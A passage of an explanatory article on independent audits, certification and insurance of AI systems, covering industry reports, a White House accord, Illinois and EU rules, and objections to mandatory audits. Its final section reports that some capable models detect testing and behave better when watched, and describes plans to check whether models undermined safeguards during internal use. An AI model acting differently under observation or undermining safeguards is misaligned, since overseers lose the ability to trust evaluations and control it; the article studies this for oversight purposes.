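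Technical guidance for evaluators would have helped with the web search error in the Astra score. It would not have given SecureBio a fifth day, because it does not bind the companies that grant access. Red-teaming by people also falls outside the definition of an automated evaluation.

The companies' view appears in a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum (2025). It says outside assessments can complement internal teams by confirming a safety claim, adding independence to the method or supplying missing expertise. The report recommends that companies use them "where appropriate," which leaves the decision to the developer, whereas Brundage and colleagues want outside audits to be routine. There is a sensible case for some discretion, since a minor update to a model may not need a new audit. But a developer is most likely to find an audit inappropriate when it expects a bad result.

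Most makers of filters, sepsis alarms and legal assistants do not build frontier models, so a framework from Carnegie Mellon University may be more relevant to them. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) found that few existing tools evaluate both an AI system's results and how people designed, built and deployed it. Workado's text detector shows why both matter, since asking about its training data would have exposed a weakness that the advertised score hid. The Carnegie Mellon team built a prototype for outside assessors to examine both. It has gone through only early testing, which is too little to tell whether two assessors using it on the same product would agree.

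### The White House accord and the law

On September 29, 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator." OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four assessors.

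According to CNBC, the push for outside evaluators left unresolved who would fund them, how much access they would get and who they would report to. A promise to use an independent auditor also leaves unclear whether a firm with other business at the company, such as Accenture, counts as independent.

Kokotajlo argues that only a legal requirement would change the balance of power. Illinois has adopted a partial one. A law signed on July 6, 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 1, 2028, and to publish summaries. These audits check whether a company follows the law and its own policies, not whether its model is dangerous.

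Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. The code leaves open how much is adequate, so a company in a hurry might decide that four days is enough.

### Certificates sold to AI companies

Certificates offer a simpler signal than audit reports, and a market for them is forming. In May 2026, AIQA Global (2026), a Chicago company that rates how well organizations govern their use of AI, published six principles for sellers of this kind of assurance. Under these principles, for example, assurers should be independent of the organizations they evaluate and should document their evidence so that a qualified outsider could reach the same conclusion.

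The company's announcement compares AIQA to Underwriters Laboratories, founded in Chicago in 1894 to test new electrical technology. The comparison flatters AIQA, because Underwriters Laboratories tested the technology itself, while AIQA rates governance, meaning an organization's policies and controls for its AI. A company could have excellent governance on paper and still sell a text detector that misses half of all AI writing.

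AIQA also has commercial clients, the first of which was a law firm. If it rates these clients, their fees are the kind of commercial tie that AIQA warns about in its first principle. Many established certifiers and credit rating agencies work this way, so the arrangement isn't scandalous, but AIQA's principles don't remove the problem. AIQA promises to continuously update its methodology, but this promise doesn't cover how often it re-examines a client whose software has changed.

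An insurer that also certifies products has a better reason to be strict, because it pays for the damage when a product it certified fails. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the firm behind the AIUC-1 certification standard for AI agents, combines certification and insurance. The incentive works only for losses that the policy covers, and a wrongly accused student or a patient whose medical note contains a subtle error may never make a claim. The field is also small, and one of the company's co-founders, Rajiv Dattani, sits on METR's board.

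### The case against mandatory audits

The simplest objection to requiring outside audits is their cost. A hypothetical $5 million audit would consume about 1 percent of the annual revenue of a company just above the Illinois threshold and could bankrupt a start-up that sells a citation checker. Illinois addresses this problem by limiting the duty to large developers. Testing for 20 business days could also add four weeks of delay, but the delay can be shorter if testing overlaps with a company's own preparations, as it did with GPT-6.2 Astra. Smaller sellers need something cheaper, such as a shared test on hidden data.

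The shortage of qualified people is more serious. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom has promoted legislation for independent verification organizations, told NPR that only a few dozen organizations in the world do this work. If a law suddenly required audits from every AI company, most of those companies would have to hire people with little experience, or firms with other business to protect. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors and forming partnerships in which one firm supplies the security expertise and another the biology. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, points out that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can also do evaluations. The Illinois start date leaves the field about a year to grow, which may not be enough.

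Bad audits could also be worse than none if they persuaded people to trust an unsafe product. UK AISI has described the science as too young for an evaluation to certify that a system is safe. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people." A company sued over a harmful product might cite a clean audit in court. This is a strong argument against pass marks but a weaker one against audits, because a report that states its level of assurance, what the auditor could not see and when the finding lapses is much less likely to reassure readers falsely. But advertisements quote the verdict and leave out the rest, as LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" citations showed.

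The last objection applies mainly to the most capable models. Some can now detect when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching. If that is right, a mandatory test before release could mostly measure how well a model recognizes tests.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of humans losing control of AI, is less pessimistic. He told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current AIs do not game their tasks to pursue some long-term goal, though he also finds it very hard to show that test results hold outside test settings. Embedded evaluators can partly avoid this problem by studying what a model did during ordinary work. Apollo plans to check whether OpenAI's models have tried to undermine safeguards during internal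 use and whether monitoring would reveal the reasoning behind such an attempt. This requires access to the company's logs, which evaluators would not get from more time with a pre-release model.
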